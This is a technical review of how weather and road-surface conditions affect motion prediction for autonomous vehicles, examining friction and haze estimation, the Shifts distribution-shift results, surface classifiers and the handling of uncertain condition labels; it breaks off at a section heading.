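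The right friction coefficient $\mu$ for another car is hard to find because its tyres may grip better or worse than the autonomous vehicle's own. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) notes that no cheap sensor measures friction directly, and that the coefficient can vary within a short stretch of road if water, snow or ice lies in patches. To handle these patches, its method estimates the lowest friction in each section of road.

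A worst-case friction value is sensible for the vehicle's own planner, which will then slow down early, but it can be dangerous in a predictor. Suppose the estimated friction coefficient for a snowy street is 0.2, but the car ahead has good winter tyres and can brake as if it were 0.35. A hard limit based on the estimate would remove the forecast in which that car brakes at 3.4 m/s², and the autonomous vehicle might follow too closely. A range of friction values would be safer, with the low end allowing for cars that slide and the high end for cars that stop quickly.

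### Estimating haze from images

A predictor can also take a number that describes visibility. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Hazy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Physical Priors and Graph-Mamba*, estimate the density of haze from camera images with a standard equation for light in fog:

$$I = I_0\, e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records at a point in the image, $I_0$ is the brightness it would record in clear air, $d$ is the distance to the object, $A$ is the brightness of the haze, and $\beta$ measures how dense the haze is. When $\beta d$ is 1.5, only 22% of the light from a pedestrian reaches the camera. The network estimates $\beta$, $d$ and $A$, then solves the equation for $I_0$ to recover a clearer image. Dividing by 0.22 also makes any noise in the image about 4.5 times as large, so the design combines features from the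 recovered image with features from the original.

The predictor also uses the haze estimate to model how pedestrians influence each other. People in haze see less of those around them, so the predictor reduces one pedestrian's influence on another as $\beta$ or the distance between them grows. This makes it more fully condition-aware than a predictor that only cleans up its images, because haze also changes the behaviour it predicts.

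Chen and colleagues report that in dense haze, with visibility below 30 metres, their model's minADE was 37.2% lower and its minFDE 41.5% lower than those of the best existing models. They built the test data from ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings that were not made in haze, so the people in them walked as they would in clear air. The result is therefore good evidence about how well the model handles degraded images, but much weaker evidence about how well it predicts the way people walk in haze, where Chen and colleagues expect slower walking and tighter groups.

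### Lanes hidden under snow

Many predictors rely heavily on lane lines, which snow can cover. Meng and colleagues (2023) imitate ice and snow by masking lane lines, so that the predictor has to predict motion without them. Masking is easy and works with existing recordings, but it doesn't change how the recorded cars moved. If their drivers could see every line, the masked data still contain normal lane keeping, with part of the map missing. On a three-lane road under real snow, drivers may instead form two streams along the wheel ruts, and masking can't add that behaviour to the data.

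Another approach is to give the predictor a measure of the map's reliability. *Integration of uncertainty aware map estimation and BEV features* (2026) combines an estimated map and its uncertainty with bird's-eye-view features of the scene, and reports particularly large gains where the map is poor. The method addresses poor maps in general, but snow-covered roads would be a natural use for it, because the lane estimate should become less certain there and the predictor could rely more on sensor data.

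Tyre tracks in snow also show where people have driven. *Tire Track Identification* presents a camera method that uses these tracks to find the drivable part of a snow-covered road. It is meant to help the automated vehicle find its own way, but the tracks would be useful to a predictor as well, since the next driver will probably follow them.

### Manoeuvres and recorded weather

*Trajectory Prediction for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Han, Lü and colleagues, 2026) combines deep learning with turn recognition. Turns are a sensible focus in bad weather because a car that brakes while turning reaches the limit of its grip sooner than one that only brakes.

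Recorded weather is the easiest input to add, since it needs no image processing. Qian, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle Driving Behavior Prediction Under Different Weather Conditions*, add it to a model that classifies neighbouring vehicles' behaviour every three seconds. They report that it improved accuracy by 11% and sensitivity, the share of a class's cases that the model identifies, by 18%. These figures are hard to rely on. They first describe data from a car company with sunny, rainy, snowy and foggy driving, but later state that they trained the model on NGSIM, a public set of US traffic recordings. All the models they compare also reach 97 or 98% accuracy while doing far worse on the less common classes, which suggests that the accuracy mostly reflects one very common class.

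Giving a predictor more information can make its forecasts less accurate. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) found that information about many of the surrounding road users had this effect in current predictors. Adding a component that compresses this information and learns to ignore the unhelpful parts improved accuracy in many cases and made the predictors more robust to disturbances in the input. The experiments did not involve weather, but a weather label could mislead a predictor in a similar way. If all the snowy recordings in a dataset came from one hilly suburb, the network could learn to treat "snowy" as a sign of steep, narrow streets, and its forecasts would then be wrong in a flat city after a snowfall. Recording the same route in every condition, as in Ithaca365, removes this link between weather and location.

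## How much accuracy is lost in conditions missing from the training data?

The main evidence comes from Shifts, a dataset that Malinin and colleagues built to test models on data unlike their training data. Predictors trained in Moscow on scenes without rain or snow had a minADE 20 to 31% higher in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Some test scenes from those two cities had rain, sleet or snow, but at least 79% had no precipitation, so the change of city may account for most of the increase.

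### The Shifts motion data

The self-driving group of Yandex, a Russian technology company, recorded 600,000 ten-second scenes in six places: Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia, Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel, and Ann Arbor in the United States. A predictor receives the first five seconds of a scene and a detailed map, then forecasts where each vehicle will be at 25 moments over the next five seconds. Every scene has tags for precipitation (none, rain, sleet or snow), season and time of day.

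| Data | Places | Precipitation | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | None | 388,406 |
| In-domain development | Moscow | None | 27,036 |
| In-domain evaluation | Moscow | None | 26,865 |
| Shifted development | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Some scenes | 9,569 |
| Shifted evaluation | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | Some scenes | 9,939 |

Researchers adjust a predictor using the development data and compute its final score on the evaluation data. Malinin and colleagues excluded Moscow scenes with precipitation from all five sets.

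Yandex included extra scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes, so errors on the Shifts dataset are probably larger than in ordinary driving. Yandex also removed scenes in which the vehicle had detected a fault in its own systems or recorded physically impossible tracks. Heavy snow can cause both problems, so the dataset may lack some of the worst weather.

### How the forecasts are scored

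The baseline predictors output five paths for each vehicle, so minADE and minFDE count the best of five. Malinin and colleagues also introduce the corrected negative log-likelihood, or cNLL. Let $e_{d,t}$ be the distance in metres between forecast path $d$ and the actual position at time step $t$, and let $c_d$ be the probability that the predictor gives to path $d$. For one vehicle, their definition simplifies to

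$$\text{cNLL} = -\ln \sum_{d} c_d \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{25} e_{d,t}^2\right)$$

A single path with a probability of 1 scores 0 if it is exactly right, 12.5 if it is 1 metre off at every step, and 50 if it is 2 metres off. A badly chosen probability raises the score much less. If one of the five paths is perfect but has a probability of only 20%, the score is at most 1.6.

The cNLL avoids a flaw in the probability-weighted ADE. Suppose a car at a T-junction is equally likely to turn left or right. A predictor that forecasts a path straight ahead, between the two turns, which no car will take, can get as good a weighted ADE as one that forecasts both turns. The predictor that forecasts both turns gets a far better cNLL.

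### Results for three predictors

Malinin and colleagues tested two baselines, each an ensemble of five networks. The first uses behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce recorded paths one position at a time. The second, the deep imitative model, generates paths with a flow, a type of network that turns random noise into varied outputs. In both ensembles, each network generates ten paths and calculates how probable each of the resulting 50 is. The ensemble averages each path's scores across the networks and keeps the top five paths. The only input is a bird's-eye picture of the map and current traffic, including speeds and accelerations, so the baselines don't directly use earlier positions.

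These baselines date from 2021. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) tests a newer predictor, HiVT*, on the same split. This predictor represents tracks and lanes as vectors rather than as an image, and uses the full five seconds of past motion and everything within 50 metres of the vehicle. The table gives each predictor's in-domain score, shifted score and the increase.

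| Measure | Behavioural cloning | Deep imitative model | HiVT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| minADE (m) | 0.777 → 1.014 (+31%) | 0.728 → 0.918 (+26%) | 0.394 → 0.473 (+20%) |
| minFDE (m) | 1.636 → 2.278 (+39%) | 1.493 → 2.000 (+34%) | 0.748 → 0.968 (+29%) |
| Weighted ADE (m) | 1.028 → 1.299 (+26%) | 1.424 → 1.754 (+23%) | 1.031 → 1.234 (+20%) |
| cNLL | 57.75 → 95.00 (+65%) | 51.19 → 78.85 (+54%) | 11.25 → 14.74 (+31%) |

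(The cNLL of HiVT* comes from a separate version that Wiederer and colleagues trained for this measure.)

HiVT* has a lower minADE on the shifted data than either baseline has in Moscow. But its weighted ADE is no better than that of behavioural cloning in Moscow and only 5% better on the shifted data. It is much better at including a path close to the actual one among its predictions, but not much better at giving that path a high probability. A planner that relies on the probabilities would therefore gain much less from HiVT* than its minADE suggests. HiVT* is also three years old, so its errors in metres do not represent the best that current predictors can do.

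The cNLL rises more than the other measures largely because it squares distances. If every distance grew by 28%, the cNLL of the behavioural-cloning ensemble would rise by about 64%, which is almost exactly the reported increase.

A single behavioural-cloning network has a minADE of 0.829 metres in-domain and 1.084 metres on shifted data, a 31% increase. An ensemble of five networks lowers both errors by about 6%, so the shift still increases error by about the same percentage.

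The average increase of 0.24 metres includes many cars that are parked or waiting. In Yandex's full evaluation pool, from which Malinin and colleagues selected the sets above, 433,576 vehicles are tagged "stationary" and 413,920 are tagged "move forward". A forecast for a parked car has almost no error in any weather, so the increase for moving cars may be closer to half a metre.

### A small gap can come from a weak predictor

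Researchers also competed on Shifts in 2021. *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the minADE of the top three entries as 0.526, 0.495 and 0.799 metres, against 0.824 metres for the baseline. These scores combine in-domain and shifted data, so they do not show whether the gap between the two had narrowed.

Tseng and colleagues report in-domain and shifted errors separately when they compare versions of their own predictor, apparently on the development data. The behavioural-cloning network they started from had an ADE of 1.632 metres in-domain and 1.519 metres on shifted data, so its error was 7% lower on the shifted scenes. Their best version had an ADE of 1.139 metres in-domain and 1.227 metres on shifted data, an increase of 8%. The best version is clearly preferable, although the original network looks more robust if only the differences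 between in-domain and shifted error are compared. A weak predictor makes so many errors in familiar scenes that unfamiliar ones may add few more.

### Is the loss due to the city or the weather?

The shifted evaluation data differ from the training data in both city and precipitation, and the published scores combine dry and wet scenes. However, most of the shifted scenes must have been dry. Of the 50,000 scenes in the full evaluation pool, 5,726 had rain, sleet or snow. Moscow supplied 30,534 scenes, of which 26,865 had no precipitation and 3,669 did. That leaves 2,057 wet scenes across the other five places. Even if all of them came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, they would make up only 21% of the 9,939 shifted scenes.

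The next table uses this upper limit to split the rise in the behavioural-cloning ensemble's minADE, from 0.777 to 1.014 metres, between precipitation and the change of city. Each row shows the dry-scene error implied by a different assumed effect of precipitation. The difference between that error and 0.777 metres is due to the change of city.

| Assumed extra error in wet scenes | Error in dry scenes (m) | Error in wet scenes (m) | Share of the rise due to the city |
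|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.014 | 1.014 | 100% |
| 15% | 0.983 | 1.131 | 87% |
| 50% | 0.919 | 1.378 | 60% |
| 100% | 0.840 | 1.680 | 27% |
| 147% | 0.777 | 1.922 | 0% |

Precipitation could explain the whole rise only if errors in wet scenes were about two and a half times those in dry ones. For SWIFT, whose training data included snow, errors differed by 15% between sunny and snowy scenes. If unseen precipitation had an effect of that size, the city would account for 87% of the rise.

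The split is only approximate because the published averages seem to be taken over vehicles rather than scenes. The shifted data make up 27% of the evaluation scenes but have a weight of about 20% in the combined scores. If wet scenes contain more or fewer vehicles than dry ones, their true weight differs from 21%.

The development data also suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on the city. In Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, the same ensemble's minADE is only 16% higher than in Moscow, about half the increase in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. By the same kind of count, at most 18% of scenes in the first three places are wet. This upper limit is similar to that for Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, although the actual shares may differ. The cNLL in the three places is still 61% higher than in Moscow, whereas it would be only about 34% higher if every distance grew by 16%. The errors there probably include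 some very large ones, which the average distance partly hides.

Shifts allows a cleaner comparison, because the precipitation scenes that Malinin and colleagues left out come from the same city as the training data.

### Dry weather does not mean dry roads

The precipitation tag does not cover the road surface, so a clear January day with packed snow on the street counts as "no precipitation".

This matters because much of the training data comes from the Russian winter. Of the 500,000 scenes in the full training pool, 287,457 are winter scenes. The training set leaves out the 49,496 scenes from outside Moscow and the 62,098 Moscow scenes with precipitation. Even if all of those were winter scenes, at least 175,863 winter scenes from Moscow would remain, or 45% of the training set. Many of them probably show cars on snow, ice or slush. The baselines were therefore trained without examples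 of falling snow but very likely with examples of slippery roads, so their scores on the shifted data do not measure the effect of an unseen road surface.

In the shifted data, precipitation also correlates with location. Snow hardly ever falls in Tel Aviv, so nearly all the snowy test scenes must come from Ann Arbor. If the predictors do badly on those scenes, the cause could be the snow, the unfamiliar American roads or both.

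### How much can a change of place cost by itself?

A new place can raise errors by far more than 31%. In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) used recordings from six intersections: four in the United States without traffic lights, and one each in Bulgaria and Tianjin, China, with them. For each intersection, they trained a separate version of GRIP++, a predictor that models how nearby road users influence each other. They then tested each version's three-second forecasts at all six intersections, which gave 36 combinations of training and test data.

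At the Tianjin intersection, a single network trained on recordings from the same place had an ADE of 0.405 metres. Networks trained at the other intersections had errors 95 to 265% higher, or up to about 1.5 metres. Ensembles of five networks trained at Tianjin had a lower error, 0.389 metres, and Shao and colleagues report that errors were 8.61 to 221% higher for ensembles trained elsewhere. The 8.61% is probably a misprint for 86.1%, since the single networks' errors rose by at least 95%.

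Weather is unlikely to explain increases of this size. Drones, which need reasonable visibility, filmed five of the six intersections, and Shao and colleagues attribute the differences to local driving habits, road structure and national culture. They do not isolate the effect of weather, so it could account for anything from none to a modest share of the increases. Each version of GRIP++ was trained on a single intersection, so the increases are also larger than one would expect from a predictor trained on a whole city. The study shows that location can have a large effect, but it does not provide a figure to subtract from the Shifts results.

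Shao and colleagues also found that, within the Tianjin data, a road user's own speed and acceleration were far more closely linked to large errors than the number or closeness of its neighbours. Of the six intersections, the two hardest to predict were among those with fast traffic. So if traffic moves faster in Ann Arbor than in Moscow, errors in metres will be larger in Ann Arbor in any weather.

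Average acceleration during the forecast period was the most important single feature for the ADE. Bad weather could raise or lower errors through this feature, since it makes most people drive more gently but causes a few cars to slide.

### A sensor forecast in unseen light snow

A driving world model forecasts what a vehicle's sensors will record next, which is a different task from forecasting the paths of road users. In *Beyond the Camera*, Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested such a model in light snow, which they had left out of its driving data. They started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model already trained on large amounts of video, and trained it further on 35 driving sequences: 23 in fog, 5 in clear weather, 5 in heavy snow, 1 in light rain and 1 in heavy rain.

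The model receives half a second of colour video, thermal video and lidar, and forecasts the next two seconds of all three. Chowdhury and colleagues compared its output with a baseline that repeats the last observed frame. This baseline is fairly strong because much of a street scene does not move. To make the comparison fair, they put the repeated frame through the same lossy compression as the model's output.

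The model improved on the repeated frame about as much in light snow, the unseen condition, as in familiar conditions. Its average error in forecast lidar distances was 1.34 metres lower than the repeated frame's in light snow, compared with 0.68 metres lower in clear weather, 1.29 metres in heavy rain and 1.46 metres in both fog and light rain. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained a separate model for each sensor. In light snow, the thermal model outperformed the repeated frame too, and the colour model did so on one of two measures of image similarity.

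This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about unseen conditions in general. The test covers only six sequences, all in light snow. The training data included heavy snow, so light snow lies between two conditions the model was trained on. Heavy snow would be a harder test for a model trained only on clear weather and rain. The original video model may also have been trained on snowy videos before Chowdhury and colleagues trained it further. Most importantly, they did not train another version with light snow included, so we can't tell how much leaving it out reduced accuracy.

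The result is even weaker evidence that the model can predict whether the car ahead will stop in time. The sensors mostly record road, trees and buildings, which shift in the image mainly because the vehicle is moving. At measured points on vehicles and other labelled objects, the average distance error across all weather was 7.2 metres, compared with 10.3 metres for the repeated frame. These figures measure error in the distance from the sensor to each point, not displacement error. If the forecast puts a car slightly too far to the left, some of the measured points fall on the background behind it, and the error there can be tens of metres even though the car is almost in the right place. Testing motion prediction would require extracting each car's path from the forecast frames and comparing it with the real path.

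### Driving tests in held-out weather

Malinin et al., Wiederer et al., Shao et al. and Chowdhury et al. compare forecasts with recordings. In a closed-loop test, the planner acts on the forecast, the vehicle moves, and the surrounding traffic responds, so the test can show whether a larger forecast error affects the vehicle's driving. A one-metre error for a car in a distant side street may change nothing, but the same error for a car about to cut in could lead to hard braking or a collision.

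None of these studies includes a closed-loop test in weather held out of training, and none measures the accuracy lost to an unseen condition alone. That would require keeping the location the same while leaving the condition out of the training data. SWIFT's evaluation kept the route the same but included every condition in the training data. The Shifts baselines were trained on data without precipitation, but they were tested in new cities.

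Simulators make it easy to hold out a type of weather from training and run the vehicle in a closed loop, but the result depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. If the other cars brake and keep their distance in snow as they do in sunshine, the test measures how well the vehicle handles snowy images, and a predictor that uses only tracks would score the same in both conditions.

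## What happens when the inferred weather or surface is wrong?

A predictor can fail even in a condition that its training data cover well, because the driving system may mistake that condition for another. In a hypothetical example, an autonomous vehicle is about to enter a junction while a car on the crossing road is 40 metres from its stop line, travelling at 50 km/h. By the braking formula, the car needs a friction coefficient of about 0.25 to stop in time, and a dry or wet road normally offers more. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car crosses the line after 3.3 seconds at about 38 km/h, even if its driver brakes as hard as the tyres allow from the start.

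Suppose the predictor has learned that such a car stops with a probability of 0.99 on a dry road and 0 on an icy one. Because the road condition is unknown, the system infers a probability of ice. It can pass on that probability, which makes the forecast a weighted mixture of the two cases, or it can pass on only the more probable condition, called a hard label.

| Inferred probability of ice | Forecast of a stop, weighted mixture | Forecast of a stop, hard label |
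|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 69% | 99% |
| 49% | 50% | 99% |
| 51% | 49% | 0% |

Suppose a planner enters the junction only if the other car is at least 95% likely to stop. With the mixture, it would enter when the system gives ice a 2% probability and wait when the probability is 30%. With the hard label, it would enter in both cases. The mixture does not help if the road is icy and the system still gives ice only 2%. The correct forecast of the other car stopping is then 0%, and both methods are almost completely wrong.

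### Too much grip or too little

For the crossing car, overestimating grip is the dangerous error, while underestimating it only makes the autonomous vehicle wait for a car that was going to stop anyway. For a car ahead in the same lane, underestimating grip is the dangerous error, as in the earlier case of the car with good winter tyres. If the system mistakes a dry road for a snowy one and the car ahead brakes as hard as it can from 50 km/h, the forecast for two seconds later puts that car 22 metres past the point where it began braking, but it has actually stopped after 12 metres.

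An overestimate of friction is worse if the planner also uses it for the vehicle's own braking. The system then predicts that the crossing car will stop, and overestimates how hard its own vehicle can brake if it doesn't. *Adaptive Trajectory Planning and Optimization at Limits of Handling* (2019) compares a planner that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 with one that uses the current value, on roads where the real value is 0.55 or 0.95. With the adaptive planner, the vehicle slid less in an evasive manoeuvre on the wet road and could use all the available grip on the dry one.

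### How well do cameras recognise the condition?

The weather classifier in *SWIFT* correctly labels 98.03% of sunny test images, 97.64% of night images, 93.85% of snowy images and 91.21% of rainy images, where light rain and sleet cause errors. If the four conditions have equal numbers of test images, rain and snow account for 78% of all mistakes. A single accuracy figure can hide this difference between conditions. If nine scenes in ten were sunny and the rest rainy, the classifier would be right 97% of the time overall while still mislabeling 9% of the rainy scenes.

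SWIFT's test images come from the same drives as its training images, so its accuracy in a new snowfall could be lower. In *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning*, Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025) measured how much a classifier's accuracy drops at unfamiliar sites, using 21,653 labelled images from 45 roadside cameras in New York State. The network classified 80.8% of images correctly when every camera site was also in the training data, but only 69.1% at sites that were not.

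Sutter and colleagues then added a second model that combines the network's output with six values from a weather forecast, including temperature and snow depth. Accuracy rose to 86.8% at familiar sites and 80.7% at new ones. The forecast helped nearly twice as much at new sites, probably because a temperature below freezing means much the same at every site, while the view and lighting differ from camera to camera.

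The table shows the share of each condition that the classifier recognised at new sites. The last column also includes a small gain from averaging several models.

| Actual condition | Camera only | Camera and weather forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 65.8% | 90.1% |
| Wet | 70.6% | 75.9% |
| Snow | 59.8% | 77.1% |
| Severe snow | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| Poor visibility | 75.0% | 76.8% |

As with SWIFT, the final model makes more mistakes in bad conditions than on dry roads. Sutter and colleagues point out that 95.5% of its errors fall into a neighbouring class, such as wet instead of snow. Mistaking snow for a wet road is still a serious error for a motion predictor, because with the typical friction values given earlier, it reduces the expected braking distance at 50 km/h from 33 to 20 metres.

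Some of the New York cameras are poor, so a vehicle's own cameras might do better. But the new sites had the same kinds of weather as the old ones, so this tests only new places. *Continual Cross-Dataset Adaptation in Road Surface Classification* (2023) describes a similar problem in earlier classifiers of road material, which did poorly when trained on one dataset and tested on others.

### Why black ice becomes "wet"

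A classifier usually computes a score $s_k$ for each label $k$ on its list and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so all of the probability goes to the labels it has, even if none of them is correct. RoadSaw, a dataset described in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023), has four surface conditions: dry, damp, wet and very wet. Suppose a classifier with these labels is given an image of black ice and computes scores of 1, 2, 4 and 1. The softmax formula converts these scores into a probability of 81% for "wet". If the image is so unusual that every score is 10 points lower, the probability is still 81%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A high probability therefore means that "wet" fits better than the other labels, but it may still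 fit badly.

The New York list has no label for ice either. In the junction example, a system that classifies black ice as wet asphalt would assume a friction coefficient of about 0.5, twice what the crossing car needs to stop, and predict that the car will stop. A flooded street would also be labeled "wet" or "very wet".

More labels would help with conditions that developers anticipate. But a single label for the whole view can also be wrong when the road surface is mixed, such as asphalt with patches of snow.

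### Maps of grip on the road ahead

A network can instead estimate grip as a number for each point on the road. Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data*, recorded 37 hours (1,538 km) of driving in Finland with a colour camera, three thermal cameras and a lidar. An optical sensor on the same car used lasers to estimate the thickness of water, ice and snow on the road, and converted this into a grip value. The researchers matched each value to images taken shortly before, when that piece of road was still ahead, and trained the network to predict it.

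They tested the network on stretches of road left out of training and on three separate drives. The table gives the root mean square error, a typical error that weights large mistakes more heavily. The second column is the standard deviation of each test set's grip values, roughly the error from always guessing that set's average.

| Test data | Standard deviation of grip | Error, colour camera only | Error, all three sensor types |
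|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out stretches, same days as training | 0.201 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Drive in the dark with falling snow | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Drive on snowy roads | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.112 |
| Drive on wet and slushy roads | 0.159 | 0.106 | 0.099 |

With all sensors, the error was 1.7 to 1.9 times as large on the separate drives as on the held-out stretches. In the dark with falling snow, the network was hardly better than a constant guess, although it had to find the right general level itself. Snow and slush were in the training data, so an unseen condition could be even harder.

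An error of 0.1 in the estimated friction coefficient affects the predicted braking distance far more on a slippery road than on one with good grip. If the true coefficient is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.7, the predicted braking distance from 50 km/h is 14 metres and the actual distance is 12. If the true coefficient is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, the predicted distance is 49 metres and the actual distance is 98. Maanpää and colleagues do not report the error for icy roads separately. They also think the optical sensor is accurate to 0.1 at best, so their reported errors mostly show how well the network reproduces the sensor's readings.

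In one scene, the network missed the low grip of an area under deep water, even though it was not limited to a fixed list of labels. Its accuracy in the adjacent lane is unclear because the sensor only measured where the car drove. This gap matters little for a vehicle planning its own path, but a motion predictor needs estimates of the grip under other cars, which are mostly in other lanes or on other roads.

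Maanpää and colleagues want future networks to output their uncertainty as well. SIWNet already does this when it estimates winter road friction from camera images, according to *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024).

### Wheel slip measures grip too late

A vehicle can also measure friction through its own tyres, but only near the limit of grip. A gentle stop, for example, shows only that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.2. Some methods instead estimate friction from the small amount of tyre slip in gentle driving, which varies with the surface. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) notes that this signal is noisy and does not always match the available grip.

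Ojala's method, FrictionMap, estimates friction from a recording after the drive. It reconstructs the car's motion and tyre forces from ordinary sensors, then keeps only the moments when a tyre slips by more than about 15%. At those moments the tyre is at its limit of grip, so the friction coefficient is the horizontal force divided by the load. FrictionMap then fills in the values between these points along the route. Its average error was 0.050, compared with 0.103 to 0.288 for eight versions of filters that estimate friction during the drive.

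The test was a simulation on a flat road, with aggressive driving so that the tyres would slip often. Ojala expects worse results in natural driving. An autonomous vehicle carrying passengers will try to avoid wheel slip, so it would collect few usable data points, and all of them would describe road it has already passed.

Slip measurements are more precise than a camera's rough classification, but a camera covers the road further ahead. In initial simulations, *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* finds that a planner performs unsatisfactorily with either source alone but comes close to the best possible behaviour with both. This finding applies to the vehicle's own path, and slip measurements would add little about the road under a crossing car.

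### Reports from other cars and weather stations

Cars that have already driven the crossing road could report how slippery it was. The system in *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* takes the median of the estimates from recent cars, for example those from the past hour. In simulation, the largest error was about 10% once at least 50 cars had contributed. However, the estimator is also affected by distribution shift. Its errors were about ten times as large for extreme manoeuvres that were missing from its training data. It also covers only curved roads, so it would miss ice on straight bridges.

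A median over an hour also reacts slowly. If a road freezes suddenly and traffic is steady, most of the estimates still describe the unfrozen road for the next half hour.

In *Road Friction Estimation for Connected Vehicles using Supervised Machine Learning*, Panahandeh, Ek and Mohammadiha (2017) predicted up to two hours ahead whether a stretch of road would be slippery. They used reports from Volvo cars in Gothenburg and half-hourly data from weather stations at three places in the city. The table shows their neural network's results for 30 minutes ahead, next to the error from always guessing the more common class.

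| Stretch of road | Slippery samples | Error of a constant guess | Error of the network | Slippery cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 30% | 21% | 88% |
| Second | 27% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
| Third | 47% | 47% | 35% | 57% |

On the second stretch, the network did slightly worse than always guessing "not slippery", and it missed about three quarters of the slippery cases. Panahandeh and colleagues had only 370 to 693 samples per stretch, so a larger fleet might do considerably better. They summarise their results as an error rate of "20 to 30%", but a warning with that error rate can be useful on one road and useless on another.

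### Passing the uncertainty on to the predictor

Any of these estimates can be wrong, so the predictor should receive some indication of how reliable each one is. The closest test of hard labels against full probabilities used types of road user, not weather. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a predictor that receives the probabilities that an object is, for example, a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian. On 1,637 scenes from Tokyo, its ADE over three seconds was 0.65 metres, compared with 0.69 metres for the same design with hard labels.

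On a second dataset, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, the errors were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.44 metres. The object classifier nearly always gave one type a probability close to 100%, even for objects whose label changed from one moment to the next, so its probabilities contained little more information than hard labels. A weather classifier that assigns 99% probability to "wet" on black ice would have the same problem.

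Ivanovic and colleagues also tried a version that makes a separate forecast for each type and weights the forecasts by probability, as in the junction example. In Tokyo its ADE was 0.84 metres, worse than with hard labels. They suspect that the separate parts interfere with each other when trained together. A weighted mixture is the right calculation if the forecast for each condition is accurate, but a network that learns all the forecasts at once may not make each one accurate.

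The labels the predictor learns from also matter. Suppose 5% of the training scenes at the junction are icy. A predictor without any condition input forecasts a stop with a probability of 0.95 × 0.99 = 94%, which leaves a 6% chance that the car crosses the line. A predictor that learned from true labels and now receives "dry" leaves only a 1% chance, so on an icy road its forecast is worse than one made with no label.

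If the predictor is trained on inferred labels instead, it can learn to allow for the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier misses half of the icy scenes, 2.6% of the scenes labelled "dry" are icy, so the predictor learns to assign a stop a probability of 96% instead of 99%. This only works if the classifier makes mistakes about as often in use as it did in training.

Experiments with noisy tracks support training on imperfect inputs. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) tests two predictors with errors in the positions that other vehicles send by radio. After retraining on noisy positions, both were nearly as accurate with noise of up to 2 metres as without it. Smoothing the positions with a standard filter worked much less well. *Mind the Noise* (2026) reports that, without such measures, the path a predictor rates most probable is often the least accurate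 under heavy noise.

A predictor can also receive the estimated size of such errors. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) does this for the positions and speeds of tracked objects. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) does it for maps that the vehicle draws from its sensors, improving accuracy by up to 15%. *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) finds that the gains depend on how the road user is moving. In the examples in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026), using map uncertainty helps where lane information is unclear.

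### An experiment that would isolate the error

A researcher could measure how much a wrong weather or surface input worsens predictions by running one trained predictor four times on the same test scenes, changing only that input.

| Condition input | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| True | The accuracy with perfect knowledge of the condition |
| Inferred | The cost of the estimator's real mistakes, compared with "true" |
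| Shuffled among scenes | How much the predictor relies on the input, compared with "true" |
| None | Whether the input helps, and whether a wrong condition is worse than none |

The "none" run is fair only if the predictor sometimes received no condition during training, because otherwise a blank input is unfamiliar to it. The "shuffled" run can't replace the "inferred" run because its errors are random, while a real classifier makes particular ones, such as labeling an icy road as wet. Shuffling also leaves some labels correct by chance, about a quarter of them if there are four equally common conditions.

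Averages over all scenes would hide most of the error that wrong labels cause. SWIFT's classifier is wrong for about 6% of snowy images, so if each wrong label added a metre to the ADE, the average in snow would rise by only about 6 centimetres. The researcher should therefore report the mislabelled scenes separately. A predictor that uses only tracks and the condition input would also be easier to interpret, because camera images can reveal the weather even when the label is wrong.

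No study appears to have run all four versions on road traffic, and the ablation study in *SWIFT* did not include wrong labels. *Context-Informed Ship Trajectory Prediction via Conditional Attention* (2026) tests two of the four on ships. One model had an error of 5.10 km with wind and wave data and 8.89 km without them. A simpler design, which just appended these data to the ship's track, improved only from 9.28 to 9.20 km, so the benefit depends heavily on how the network uses the input. Wind and waves push a ship directly, whereas rain affects a car mostly through its driver and its tyres, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about road traffic.

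One small demonstration used deliberately wrong labels. Ivanovic and colleagues labeled everything in a street scene as a pedestrian, including the cars. Their predictor then forecast that the cars would continue at walking speed, although its input still included their recorded tracks. They did not measure the error, and the labels described road users instead of the weather. But if a predictor relies on a condition label as much as this one relied on its type labels, a false "dry" label could outweigh early signs in a car's track that it is starting to slide.

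## How should a test for unseen conditions be built?

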